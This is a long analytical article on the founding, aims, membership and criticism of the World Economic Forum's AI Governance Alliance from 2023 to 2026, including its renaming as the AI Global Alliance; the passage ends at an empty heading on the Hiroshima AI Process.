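# The launch of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, June 2023

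## How the Alliance came to be announced on 15 June 2023

The AI Governance Alliance brings together companies, governments, universities and civil society groups to work on guidance for generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, sound, video or code. The World Economic Forum (2023) announced it in a press release from Geneva on 15 June 2023. The Alliance still exists in late 2026, though the Forum now lists it as the AI Global Alliance.

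### The Forum and its technology centre

The Forum is a Geneva-based non-profit that brings business, political and other leaders together, most famously at its annual meeting in the Swiss resort of Davos. The Forum's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) records more than 2,700 leaders from 130 countries and 480 sessions at the January 2023 meeting. Between meetings, its staff run projects with companies and governments and publish reports, toolkits and recommendations. These recommendations aren't binding, and the Forum can't pass a law, fine a company or order a developer to withdraw a model.

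The Forum's AI work in 2023 was part of its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which has its San Francisco base in the Presidio, a former army post. ("Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's phrase for the economic and social change that new digital and biological technologies bring.) The Centre leads a network that had grown to 19 centres by 2023, and the annual report gives examples of how the network's documents can influence policy. The Indian centre wrote a framework for AI in agriculture, which the state government of Telangana adopted. The Japanese centre contributed recommendations to ministerial meetings of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. Centres in Rwanda and Azerbaijan drew up roadmaps for their countries' AI strategies. Any legal force in these cases had to come from a government. The Forum picked these successes for its own report, so they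 are better evidence of how its documents can influence policy than of how often they do.

The Forum calls its way of working "multistakeholder". The term describes a body in which companies, governments, academics and civil society sit together, unlike an intergovernmental body such as the G7, which seats only states. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, campaigns, charities and trade unions. In the launch release, the Forum cited its "50 years of expertise in multistakeholder partnerships" as its qualification for running the Alliance. But the term is fairly undemanding, since a body can be multistakeholder whatever share of the seats each group holds and whoever decides when the groups disagree.

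### From ChatGPT to mid-June 2023

The launch came six and a half months after the product that made generative AI a household subject. The main events in between were these:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public, as the HISTORY.com editors recount in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).
- Late March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
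- 19–21 May 2023: the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and agreed to start the Hiroshima AI Process, their joint work on rules for advanced AI.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in which AI researchers and the heads of leading labs ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 7 June 2023: the UK government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety later in the year.
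- 14 June 2023: the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, the EU's planned law on AI, which opened the way to talks with the member states.

The pause letter's own page dates it 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates the signature of Bengio, the Montreal institute's founder, to 29 March, and Akhil (2023) presented the letter to subscribers of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* on 31 March. The British and European dates come from the Forum's *Europe introduces first-ever AI rules*, a monthly news round-up that lists the Forum's own launch second, after the Parliament's vote.

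In the week of the launch, the UN secretary-general also backed a proposal from some AI executives for an international AI watchdog, according to iTnews' *World Economic Forum launches AI Governance Alliance*. The Forum was therefore entering a crowded field and had to argue that there was still room for the Alliance.

However, the Forum had begun before most of the governments on that list. Its summit on generative AI took place three weeks before the Hiroshima meeting.

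### The April summit

The Forum held "Responsible AI Leadership: A Global Summit on Generative AI" at its Presidio centre on 26–28 April 2023. On the opening day the Oman Observer carried *The key to responsible AI development* (2023), an article by Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder and then its executive chairman, and Cathy Li, its head of AI, data and metaverse. They described the chance to steer the technology as "closing fast" and cited the pause letter and the quarrel it had started as proof that companies and governments urgently needed to agree on shared guidelines, but they did not endorse the pause. The letter probably did not cause the summit, since four weeks is very little time to assemble over 100 senior people for three days. More likely, the Forum was already preparing the meeting and the letter supplied a good argument for it.

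The partner was AI Commons, a non-profit backed by AI practitioners, academics and non-governmental organisations. The Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), a release of 1 May, describes the Forum as the summit's host and AI Commons as its partner, while AI Commons' *Responsible Generative AI Leadership Summit* describes the two as joint hosts. The difference matters only because the June launch release does not mention AI Commons, and the Alliance was the Forum's alone.

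Four people co-chaired the meeting:

- Pascale Fung, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology
- Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics
- Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a technical fellow for AI at LinkedIn
- Amir Banifatemi, a director of AI Commons

The summit also had its own steering committee, which the Forum listed in *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023), the document that came out of the meeting. The committee included three people from Meta, two from Google and one from Sony, as well as Bengio and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania. The wider list of contributors is more mixed. It includes Singapore's communications minister, Denmark's tech ambassador, officials from the US State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, an analyst from the OECD (the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries)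 and staff of non-profits such as the Partnership on AI and the Center for Humane Technology. A large share of the others came from companies. No trade union is on the list, although the summit covered effects on workers.

Over 100 people attended, and the Forum described a "bottom-up process" of panel discussions and working sessions, "with participants reaching consensus on critical areas". The Forum claimed agreement on areas, which is much weaker than agreement on each of the document's 30 recommendations. It mentioned no vote, and there is no record of dissent. It is not obvious that the group would have agreed on whether to pause training, the hardest question of that spring. Bengio had just signed a letter calling for a pause, while several of the companies present were training large models. The 30 recommendations do not include a pause. The participants may have reached consensus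 by leaving out what divided them, but the published record is too thin to show this.

The list also changed between the meeting and the list's publication. On 1 May the Forum wrote that participants had "deliberated on several key recommendations", which it summarised under four headings, from transparency to open innovation. By mid-June there were 30 recommendations. Some of that increase is surely the difference between a press summary and a full text, but the Forum's account does not show how much of the final wording the participants settled in San Francisco and how much was drafted afterwards.

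The summit closed with a commitment to keep working together on the problems of generative AI. The commitment had no date or budget, and the Forum did not yet name a new organisation. The Forum's page for the Presidio Recommendations dates them to 14 June 2023, almost seven weeks after the summit and one day before the Alliance's launch. The timing looks deliberate, because the launch release describes the Alliance as building on the summit's recommendations. One of the 30 recommendations calls on policy-makers for a global AI governance initiative, and the Forum responded with an initiative of its own.

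### The earlier Global AI Action Alliance

The Alliance was at least the third standing body on AI that the Forum had created in about four years. In 2019 the Forum formed a Global AI Council to steer its AI activity, with members such as Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. It launched a second body, the Global AI Action Alliance (GAIA), on 28 January 2021 during its online Davos Agenda event.

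GAIA closely resembled the later Alliance. The Forum's *Supplemental Information* (2021), a fact sheet for the press, describes it as a "multi-stakeholder collaboration platform" with over 100 companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and academics. More than 175 organisations had already proposed ethical principles for AI, and GAIA was meant to help turn principles into tools that organisations could use. The launch announcement, preserved in Finextra's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance for responsible AI*, lists nine initial areas of work, including a certification mark for responsible AI systems, exchanges between legislators, the reduction of bias and the use of AI to widen access to justice.

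Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, co-chaired the 2021 body's steering committee. According to VentureBeat, its members included the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation. Henrietta Fore, UNICEF's executive director, was also a member. The 2021 body therefore gave organised labour a formal place in its leadership, which the April 2023 summit did not.

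GAIA's money came from Dhar's foundation, which gave it $500,000, according to VentureBeat. On the day of the launch the foundation also announced a $40 million commitment to data science and AI for the public good, but according to the fact sheet that sum was for grants to non-profits working on the environment, jobs and education. IBM contributed in kind, promising to share its approach to AI ethics, its internal governance structure and consulting expertise with organisations that engaged with GAIA. Because IBM sells consulting, this was plausibly also a way to meet customers.

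It is hard to establish what became of GAIA. Its members took part in a workshop for a blueprint on equity and inclusion in AI that the World Economic Forum (2022) released in June of that year, but there is little record of it after that. When Schwab and Li listed the Forum's contributions to digital governance in April 2023, they named a coalition for online safety and a digital trust initiative but did not mention GAIA. The pages on the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in the 2022–23 annual report include the April summit but not GAIA. Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's head of AI when GAIA began, is listed among the summit's contributors as executive director of another organisation, the Centre for Trustworthy Technology in Austin, Texas, which was a new member of the Forum's network.

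All of this suggests that GAIA had gone quiet by the spring of 2023. The Forum's undated biography *Vilas Dhar* still lists Dhar as GAIA's co-chair, but such biographies often aren't updated when someone leaves a post, so it is weak evidence that GAIA was still active. No source records that GAIA closed or merged into the new Alliance.

In the launch release, the Forum wrote that the Alliance "expands on the existing framework and builds on the recommendations" from the April summit, without explaining which framework it meant. GAIA is the obvious candidate, and there was continuity between the two bodies. IBM co-chaired GAIA and endorsed the Alliance. Firth-Butterfield went on to serve on the Alliance, according to New America's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*.

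But the phrase could equally refer to whatever framework the summit itself had produced. *We must come together to ensure an AI future* (Jurgens, 2023), an article explaining the launch, suggests a third possibility. In it Jeremy Jurgens, a Forum managing director also quoted in the release, wrote that the initiative "builds upon existing frameworks", in the plural. He had just gone through the proposals of the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others, so he most naturally meant the AI principles already in circulation. The phrase in the release probably has the same meaning, with a careless singular, though no source settles the question.

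The Forum's later history of the Alliance doesn't clarify whether it was connected to GAIA. The timeline in *About the AI Global Alliance* starts in June 2023 with "Launch of the AI Global Alliance", a name the body did not yet have. It traces the Alliance's origin to the San Francisco summit and doesn't mention GAIA. Since the Forum applied the new name retroactively, the omission of GAIA is only weak evidence that the two were unconnected. If the Forum did mean in 2023 to present the Alliance as GAIA's successor, it could have done so by naming GAIA.

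## What the Alliance said it would do

### The goal and the three priority areas

In the launch release, the Forum said the Alliance's primary goal was to "formulate and implement practical recommendations" on how to design, develop and deploy generative AI responsibly, but it did not define "responsible". Those three stages cover the whole life of a system, from deciding what it should do to its daily use.

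The word "implement" is the hardest to account for, because the Forum's recommendations aren't binding. The Alliance could implement its advice only through its members, and nothing in the release requires them to follow it. The four technology executives the Forum quoted all welcomed the Alliance, but none promised to change a product or delay a launch.

The Forum wanted the Alliance both to speed up the writing of ethical guidelines and to "maximize the economic and social value" of generative AI. Wider use of the technology was therefore part of the plan from the start, which matters when interpreting the Alliance's later change of name.

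The release gives little more than the names of the three priority areas. In his article on the launch, Jurgens explained what work each would involve.

The technical area, "Safe systems and technologies", covered shared terminology, traceability, reliable ways to evaluate models, and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct where a model's training data came from and how its developers trained it, or identify which system produced a particular image. A good deal of regulation depends on this work, since a ban on "unsafe" models has little effect until people agree what counts as unsafe and how to measure it.

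On "sustainable applications and transformation", Jurgens wrote of aligning generative AI with society's long-term goals, addressing bias and promoting transparency. Little of this concerned the environment. The most concrete task he named was to give business and government leaders the "knowledge and foresight" to use generative AI well in their own organisations, which is closer to help with adoption than to oversight.

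Under "resilient governance and regulation", the Alliance would work with policy-makers and others to "establish ethical frameworks and regulatory measures" for generative AI. It would also assess the technology's effects on society, promote equity and inclusion, and help design "governance blueprints". The Alliance could contribute to regulation only by drafting and persuasion. Jurgens did not name any government that had agreed to use the blueprints.

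### The Presidio Recommendations

The 30 recommendations from the April summit are much more specific. The Forum grouped them under three themes:

- Responsible development and release (nos. 1–16). Developers should test models against benchmarks and again for each particular use. They should employ diverse red teams, meaning groups that probe a model for weaknesses, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Legislators should revisit copyright law.
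- Open innovation and international collaboration (nos. 17–21). The starting point here is that advanced research is concentrated in private companies in a few countries. The remedies include joint research programmes with universities, an open registry of source code, models and datasets, and possibly a public platform that offers computing power, data and trained models across borders.
- Social progress (nos. 22–30). Workers should get support and take an active part in the shift to AI. Governments should build up their own AI expertise and spend more on research computing. Other items concern AI literacy, access in developing countries and models for underrepresented languages.

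Some of these would cost nobody much. No. 24, for example, is a call to "foster diverse modes of thinking".

Recommendation 13, which would be expensive to carry out, calls for policy-makers and businesses to create a step-by-step review of AI models and products, both before and after release, similar to the checks in clinical trials or car manufacturing. An independent auditor or an international agency should oversee the review, and certification or licensing is listed as a possible way to limit the risks. A certificate shows customers that a model has passed, but a developer can usually release a model without one, whereas releasing a model without a required licence is illegal. An auditor might be a private firm that the developer pays, while an international agency would need the agreement of states. The recommendation doesn't specify which of these options to use, or whether a model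 that failed the review could still go on sale.

Recommendation No. 21 is broad but tentative, stating that policy-makers "should consider devoting efforts" to a global AI governance initiative. It would bring together experts from many fields, ease access to infrastructure and help countries harmonise their responses to AI's risks. The Alliance fits part of that description, but the recommendation is addressed to policy-makers, and a body founded by the Forum can harmonise national responses only if governments cooperate.

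The release does not take up auditing or licensing. Jurgens wrote that the Alliance "incorporates the preliminary recommendations" from the summit, which on a generous reading would include no. 13, on an auditor. But he singled out terminology, benchmarks and traceability, which come from the same theme, and left out the auditor. The release also omits the certification mark that GAIA had planned in 2021.

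The Forum had a good reason to leave the matter out of its press release, because the companies it wanted as members disagreed with each other. Three weeks before the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whom the Forum quoted in the release, had publicly backed licences for the most capable models. IBM had argued instead for rules on particular uses of AI. Given that disagreement, it is probably too simple to say that the Forum was sparing the companies. The omission may also reflect length, since a short press release has no room for 30 recommendations.

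### If a developer ignored the advice

The Forum promised "guidance, tools and resources". Tools such as checklists and assessment frameworks help an organisation follow guidance. None of this binds anyone. For example, if the Alliance advised developers to have outside experts test every new model before release, a member could still release a model without such a test.

- The Alliance could do almost nothing. The Forum might publish a sterner paper or stop inviting the company, but it announced no penalties at the launch and no procedure for complaints.
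- A regulator is a public authority with legal powers. If the law required the test, the regulator could fine the developer or, with the right powers, order it to withdraw the model. If the law did not require the test, the Alliance's advice would give the regulator no new power.
- A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes technical requirements that organisations usually adopt voluntarily. ISO would not punish the developer. But if the test were part of a standard, an auditor could refuse to certify the developer, and customers who insisted on a certificate could buy elsewhere.
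- The White House commitments were voluntary promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made to the US government on 21 July 2023. One was to have internal and external experts test models before release. A company that skipped the tests would have broken a specific public promise. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could conceivably have treated that as deception, but the commitments themselves carried no penalty.
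- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for safety research and the exchange of good practice on the most capable models, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. (Despite its name, it is not part of the World Economic Forum.) Membership depends on a commitment to safety, so the other companies could question the developer's place in the group. They could not stop the release.

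The Alliance's advice is also weaker than the White House commitments because its members have not necessarily agreed to it. *AI Agents in Action* (2025), one of the Alliance's later papers, carries a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or of all its members and partners. A member could therefore ignore the paper without breaking a promise. The advice can still gain force if a government adopts it as policy, as Telangana did with the Indian centre's framework for agriculture.

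### From "Governance" to "Global"

By January 2024 the three priority areas had become three working groups. On 18 January the Forum announced their first papers in a release, *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Indian newspaper DT Next reported that the safe-systems paper offered a framework for developing and deploying AI responsibly. According to IT-Online, the applications group's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* advised organisations to evaluate the technology one use at a time and to manage the changes it would bring. The governance group's paper compared national approaches and called for international coordination and standards.

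By then "sustainable applications" had become "responsible applications". The Forum does not seem to have explained the change, but "sustainable" may have sounded too environmental.

The Alliance's stated mission changed later and more substantially. In January 2024, Li described the Alliance in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies* as committed to responsible AI development, application and governance. On its 2026 page about the Alliance, the Forum describes the mission as promoting "the global adoption of AI", which should be accountable, transparent and in line with society's needs, and helping organisations find new opportunities for innovation, efficiency and growth.

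The Forum seems to have dropped "Governance" from the Alliance's name in the winter of 2025–26. *AI Agents in Action*, which the Forum dates to 27 November 2025, still refers to the AI Governance Alliance. The Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty*, dated 20 January 2026, has "AI Global Alliance" on its cover. The Forum doesn't appear to have announced the change or given a reason. Its timeline uses the new name from the start and has no entry for a renaming. The abbreviation AIGA fits both names, which may be part of why the Forum chose "Global".

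Like the Forum, an international network of government AI safety institutes moved away from the vocabulary of 2023. It dropped "safety" from its name in early December 2025 to reflect a "re-focus" of its priorities, according to *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025). There is no evidence that either renaming influenced the other.

The Alliance's purpose arguably changed with its name, from writing recommendations on responsible AI to driving AI adoption. It could succeed at the first even if companies decided to use less AI, but not at the second. Of the seven tracks on the Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page, only two centre on governance or technical guardrails. The other five deal with AI in industry, national competitiveness, companies organised around AI, energy, and MINDS, a programme that recognises successful business uses. The timeline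 lists seven reports for the first half of 2026, and judging by their titles, only the one on AI agents is mainly about controlling AI systems.

*Rethinking AI Sovereignty* shows the new emphasis. The Forum wrote it with the consultancy Bain & Company to advise governments on where to invest, and its foreword describes a "race for AI infrastructure". The paper lists regulation that slows the building of this infrastructure among the local barriers that governments may need to address. In 2023 the Alliance meant to help write regulation. The comparison is slightly unfair, since rules on infrastructure such as data centres differ from rules on the safety of models, but it is hard to imagine the 2023 Alliance choosing this subject.

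However, the Alliance was working on adoption before it took its new name. It launched a report series called *Industries in the Intelligent Age* in January 2025, and Digitalisation World's *Advancing AI transformation* records that nominations for MINDS were open while the body was still the AI Governance Alliance. The Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, which the Alliance wrote with Accenture in September 2025, offers nine "plays" for turning principles into practice. It describes responsible AI as "far from a constraint" and as what allows innovation to grow safely. Even the 2026 mission statement has a precedent in a 2021 news-agency report, carried by LatestLY, that described GAIA as an initiative to "accelerate the adoption of inclusive, transparent and trusted" AI.

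Governance work has also continued under the new name. The November 2025 paper on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software, was written mainly for organisations that adopt them, and advised giving an agent only the access its task requires and widening its autonomy only once it has proved reliable. The sequel, the Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), came out under the new name in May and drew on a working group still called Safe Systems and Technologies. The sequel's main proposal is a written authorisation for each agent, recording what the agent may do, which controls apply, who is accountable and when the organisation must renew the authorisation. In the Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), governance is still part of the steering committee's remit, alongside competitiveness and "real-world impact".

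The Alliance seems to have changed its emphasis gradually, with the change under way by January 2025, rather than adopting a new purpose when it changed its name. The governance track still brings policy-makers and regulators together, but more of the Alliance's advice is now for companies that want to use AI. The 2026 playbook says an agent must meet minimum requirements before it moves from one phase to the next, which is similar to the step-by-step review in no. 13. But the playbook leaves approval to the deploying organisation's own risk, compliance and legal staff, while no. 13 called for an independent auditor or an international agency to oversee the process.

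## Who the founding members were

The Alliance has no official list of founding members. The launch release doesn't include one, and the Forum used it to invite others to join. The term could reasonably cover the four executives who endorsed the Alliance that day, the ten people on its first steering committee, or the 250 or so members who had joined by the time the first papers came out in January 2024. The choice affects how corporate the Alliance looks. All four endorsers worked for large technology companies, but fewer than half the members of the working group on governance came from companies.

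### The four launch supporters

In the release, the World Economic Forum quoted Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta and Gary Cohn of IBM. All four knew a good deal about how governments make rules, though none was an AI researcher. Smith and Walker are lawyers, Clegg had been Britain's deputy prime minister and Cohn had been Donald Trump's chief economic adviser.

Smith called the Alliance "an important forum" for connecting industry, governments and civil society, and hoped it would help governance keep up with "the pace of technological change". Walker was more interested in producing "21st-century frameworks for 21st-century technologies", which Google would work out with governments and civil society. He also emphasized the benefits of AI more than the others did.

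Clegg wanted companies to develop the technology openly, "not just behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley". This also suited Meta, which was betting on models that other people could download and released Llama 2 on those terms a month later. Cohn spoke of creating "ethical guardrails and policy frameworks" and was the only one of the four to offer something specific, IBM's expertise. IBM did provide it, and by January 2024 its consulting arm was helping to lead two of the three working groups.

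None of the four asked the Alliance to check on their own conduct. Clegg came closest when he said that it would address the issues "openly and accountably". However, short press release statements are weak evidence of what the companies really wanted.

When the Forum invited others to contribute, it listed businesses, academia and regulatory bodies as examples. It did not mention civil society, although elsewhere in the release it promised to combine private-sector knowledge and public-sector governance with "civil society objectives". The omission may just be loose drafting, but the steering committee had a similar makeup.

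### The steering committee

The first committee, in August 2023, had ten members. Emirates 24/7's *World Economic Forum selects Omar Al Olama for Steering Committee* names all of them. The committee included all four launch supporters. The Forum added Durga Malladi of the chipmaker Qualcomm, Andrew Ng of Landing AI, the ministers responsible for AI or technology in the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, and two academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee.

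Later lists appear in the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024), which contains the first three papers, and on the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners*, the page that was current in November 2026. By sector, the three committees looked like this:

| Members from | August 2023 | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Government (ministers) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
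| Universities | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Civil society | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 17 | 15 |

These counts classify people by the job listed next to their name. Ng is the hardest to classify, since he has long taught at Stanford and is at least as well known for research as for business. He counts as business in all three lists because the 2023 list describes him as founder and chief executive of Landing AI, a software company, and the later ones as founder of DeepLearning.AI, which sells online courses. Daphne Koller, who joined by January 2024, is a former Stanford professor who runs Insitro, a drug-discovery company. If both counted as academics, business would have had exactly half the seats in August 2023, nine of 17 in January 2024 and nine of 15 in 2026.

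Five of the seven seats that the Forum added in the autumn of 2023 went to companies: OpenAI, Salesforce, the consultancy Bain & Company, Insitro and Inflection AI, a start-up then run by Mustafa Suleyman. The other two went to Sadie Creese, a professor of cybersecurity at Oxford, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. By 2026 Koller, Parker and Suleyman had left, and Joel Kaplan had replaced Clegg as Meta's representative. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had joined Walker, which gave Google as many seats as all the universities together. Anthropic, one of the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, is on none of the three lists.

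None of the ministers came from a G7 country. Al Olama, the Emirati minister, told Emirates 24/7 that the Alliance was a way to "showcase" his country's practices in generative AI. When the World Economic Forum (2024) released the papers, it quoted Paula Ingabire of Rwanda, who wanted to make sure that Rwanda and its region "do not play catch up" on AI governance. Both governments partly wanted status, but Ingabire had a good point, because Rwanda has no seat at the G7, and in the Alliance its minister sat on the same committee as the companies whose models Rwandans would use.

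The absence of civil society from the committee is harder to defend. The Forum was open about the committee's makeup, describing it in January 2024 as leaders "from the public and private sectors along with academia". But it made the Alliance as a whole sound broader, and GAIA's steering committee had included a trade union leader.

### The working groups

Civil society had places in the working groups. The governance group had 85 members in January 2024. Roughly 38 came from companies, law firms and trade associations, 15 from governments or government-linked bodies, 16 from universities and research institutes, 14 from non-profits and two from international bodies (UNICEF and Interpol). A few of these classifications are judgement calls, such as whether a think tank is a research institute or a non-profit, but changing them would not give business a majority.

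The members included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction risk; Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington; and Samuel Gregory of WITNESS, which helps people document human rights abuses on video. Officials from Japan, Germany, Switzerland and Brazil were also members. So was Dan Nechita, who ran the office of Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs steering the AI Act through the European Parliament.

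The governance group was the most mixed of the three. Companies held about two thirds of the places in each of the other two. The technical group had no government officials, but it included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. None of the three groups included a trade union.

Working group members had less influence over the Alliance's agenda than steering committee members. According to the Forum, the committee gave guidance on "the overall direction of the alliance and its working groups", while the groups' members gave "critical input and feedback to the drafts". Someone who comments on a draft can get a bad paragraph removed or a missing risk added, but it is much harder for them to change the paper's subject or get the Alliance to write a different paper. If a rights group had wanted a paper on independent auditing of models, for instance,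 the natural place to raise it was the steering committee, which included no rights groups.

This difference is easy to exaggerate, because busy executives and ministers may not have given much guidance. The Forum says the working-group members "spent numerous hours" on the drafts, and they may well have had more effect on the text. One of them was Steve Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit. He attended the Alliance's summit in San Francisco in November 2023 with over 200 others and contributed to discussions on the safe release of models and the guardrails they need, according to the institute's *IST joins the World Economic Forum’s AI Governance Alliance* (2023). By 2026 the Forum was also describing the steering committee's role more modestly, saying its members "advise on and review the outputs", which is closer to what the working groups do.

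The Forum's staff and its "project fellows" appear to have done most of the drafting. The fellows came from the two knowledge partners, IBM Consulting and Accenture. IBM supplied seven fellows for the technical paper and eight for the paper on business use, with one person working on both, and Accenture supplied six for the governance paper. On each paper, the fellows outnumbered the credited Forum staff. Executives from both firms were among the four people who signed the series' foreword, and IBM also had Cohn on the steering committee and an employee in each working group.

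The Forum probably could not have produced three papers in seven months without consultancies, which are good at this sort of work but also sell advice on AI. The paper on business use, which IBM's fellows worked on, calls an AI ethics council "indispensable for any organization" and suggests that smaller firms may need an external one. That may be sensible advice, but it also creates work for consultants. The governance paper is more critical of industry than Accenture's involvement might suggest. It mentions the fear of "regulatory capture through participation", in which companies that help regulators may end up steering them, and lists monopoly among the risks of closed models.

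### How many members there were

The Alliance grew quickly. In an autumn 2023 article, the World Economic Forum described it as "over 200 influential voices", and by January 2024 it had more than 250 members from over 200 organisations. Membership then seems to have meant little more than belonging to one of its groups, since the three working-group lists contain about 230 different people and the 17 on the steering committee bring the total close to 250.

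The World Economic Forum's later membership figures differ. Its page about the Alliance lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while the home page of the same site lists over 1,200 individual members and over 600 organisations. Perhaps one page is older, or the Forum counts members differently on each. The governance group had also grown, to over 120 people, according to the Forum's *Resilient AI Governance and Regulation*. The Forum doesn't break down any of these totals by sector, so they don't show whether the Alliance became more balanced as it grew.

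### The case against corporate influence, and the reply

Well before the Alliance existed, critics accused the Forum of giving companies a role in rule-making without public accountability. In 2016 the Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism* criticized the Global Redesign Initiative, a Forum project on the future of world governance that began in 2009. The institute, an Amsterdam-based network of activist-scholars, argued that the project would marginalize decision-making between governments.

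Three months after the Alliance's launch, a fuller version appeared in *Multistakeholderism* (Gleckman, 2023), a paper for the same institute and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The paper covers the Forum and similar bodies in general. Gleckman, a former UN official, starts from the principle that states are equal at the UN and have legal responsibilities there. In a multistakeholder body, he argues, the founders choose the members and then present a company, a ministry and a charity as equal "stakeholders", though the company has no comparable responsibilities. These bodies have no common rules for making decisions and no standards for disclosing income or conflicts of interest. He also objects that banks, accountants and manufacturers each get their own place, while farmers, women's groups and indigenous peoples have to share one as "civil society".

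Some of Gleckman's account fits the Alliance well. The Forum did choose members. Emirates 24/7 reported Al Olama's "selection", and Leoni (2023), in *AI Governance Alliance*, announced that the Forum had selected his company, Credo AI, as "a key member". Credo AI sells software for AI governance and had an employee in each of the three working groups. The point about counting describes the steering committee almost exactly, since a chipmaker, a consultancy and a drug developer had separate seats. It is much less true of the governance group, where about a dozen non-profits sat in their own right. The Forum published the names of everyone in the working groups, which is more openness than Gleckman's account suggests, but it is hard to find out what the knowledge partners paid or how the groups settled disagreements.

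The usual reply is that developers know most about the technology and that the Alliance's advice binds nobody.

The argument from knowledge has some force. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) records that many people favour self-regulation by industry because it is flexible and immediate, and the Alliance's own governance paper notes that only a few industry laboratories have the computing power to develop advanced models. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists a knowledge gap among the conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, along with rapid innovation and the concentration of resources. The argument also justifies places in the technical group better than seats on the steering committee. The technical group included Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, while Google, Meta and OpenAI sent their heads of global affairs to the steering committee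 and Salesforce sent its chief legal officer.

The better defence is that the Alliance's advice is not binding. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses industry of dominating the bodies that write Europe's AI standards, which will have legal status. The Alliance only publishes reports, so even a company that controlled it completely would control nothing more than those reports.

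However, reports can matter without being law. In *Constructing business authority in global governance*, Calmettes and Pfister (2025) argue that the Forum gains influence by bringing executives together with heads of government, which makes the executives look like natural partners in governing, and by publishing reports and rankings that officials find convenient to use. Their best evidence is the Forum's competitiveness index, which the European Commission and others have relied on. They describe the Forum over several decades, and there is much less evidence that governments have used the Alliance's papers in this way.

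Other discussions of AI governance have shown the same imbalance. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the US Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, published by Tech Policy Press, similarly finds that civil society gained more chances to take part in government-held summits in 2026 but little influence over decisions. Unlike a Senate subcommittee, though, the Forum presents the mix of members as the Alliance's main qualification. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, puts the Forum among "private sector bodies" and mentions civil society separately.

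Civil society members could comment on the Alliance's drafts but, according to the published lists, had no seat on the committee that advised on its direction. This criticism is hard to rebut, and it is narrower than the general case against the Forum, which doesn't depend on what the Alliance did. The Forum could easily have appointed someone from civil society to the committee, since Givens, Hendrycks and Gregory were already members of the Alliance.

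## The claim to complement the G7 and national governments

The Forum did not mention the G7 in its launch release. The idea that the Alliance would complement governments' work comes from an article Jurgens wrote for the Forum's website that month. He listed the UN, the OECD, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the G20's AI portal and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, and said individual countries were exploring everything from industry self-regulation to formal rules. These efforts had been promising, he wrote, "but alone they are not enough", because the speed and reach of generative AI required "global public-private collaboration". The Forum had launched the Alliance in response.

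Jurgens did not cite a request for help from any of the bodies he listed. The article includes the Forum's standard note that the views are the author's own, but he was a managing director explaining his own centre's project, so they are hard to treat as private opinions.

"Alone they are not enough" could mean that governments need help from companies, which few people would deny, or that they need a new body, run by the Forum, to get that help. Jurgens had to show that the new body was necessary, but most of what he wrote supports only the need for help.

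### The argument

Jurgens didn't set out a formal argument, but his reasoning seems to be this:

1. Generative AI develops quickly and its effects cross borders.
2. Governments can't keep up if they work only by themselves or with each other.
3. Collaboration between governments and companies supplies what is missing.
4. The Forum is well placed to convene that collaboration.

The point about speed and borders is easy to accept, since the G7 leaders had conceded on 20 May 2023 that the international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". The rest of the claim depends on what governments were doing at the time, especially in the Hiroshima AI Process, the newest item on Jurgens's list.

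### The Hiroshima AI Process

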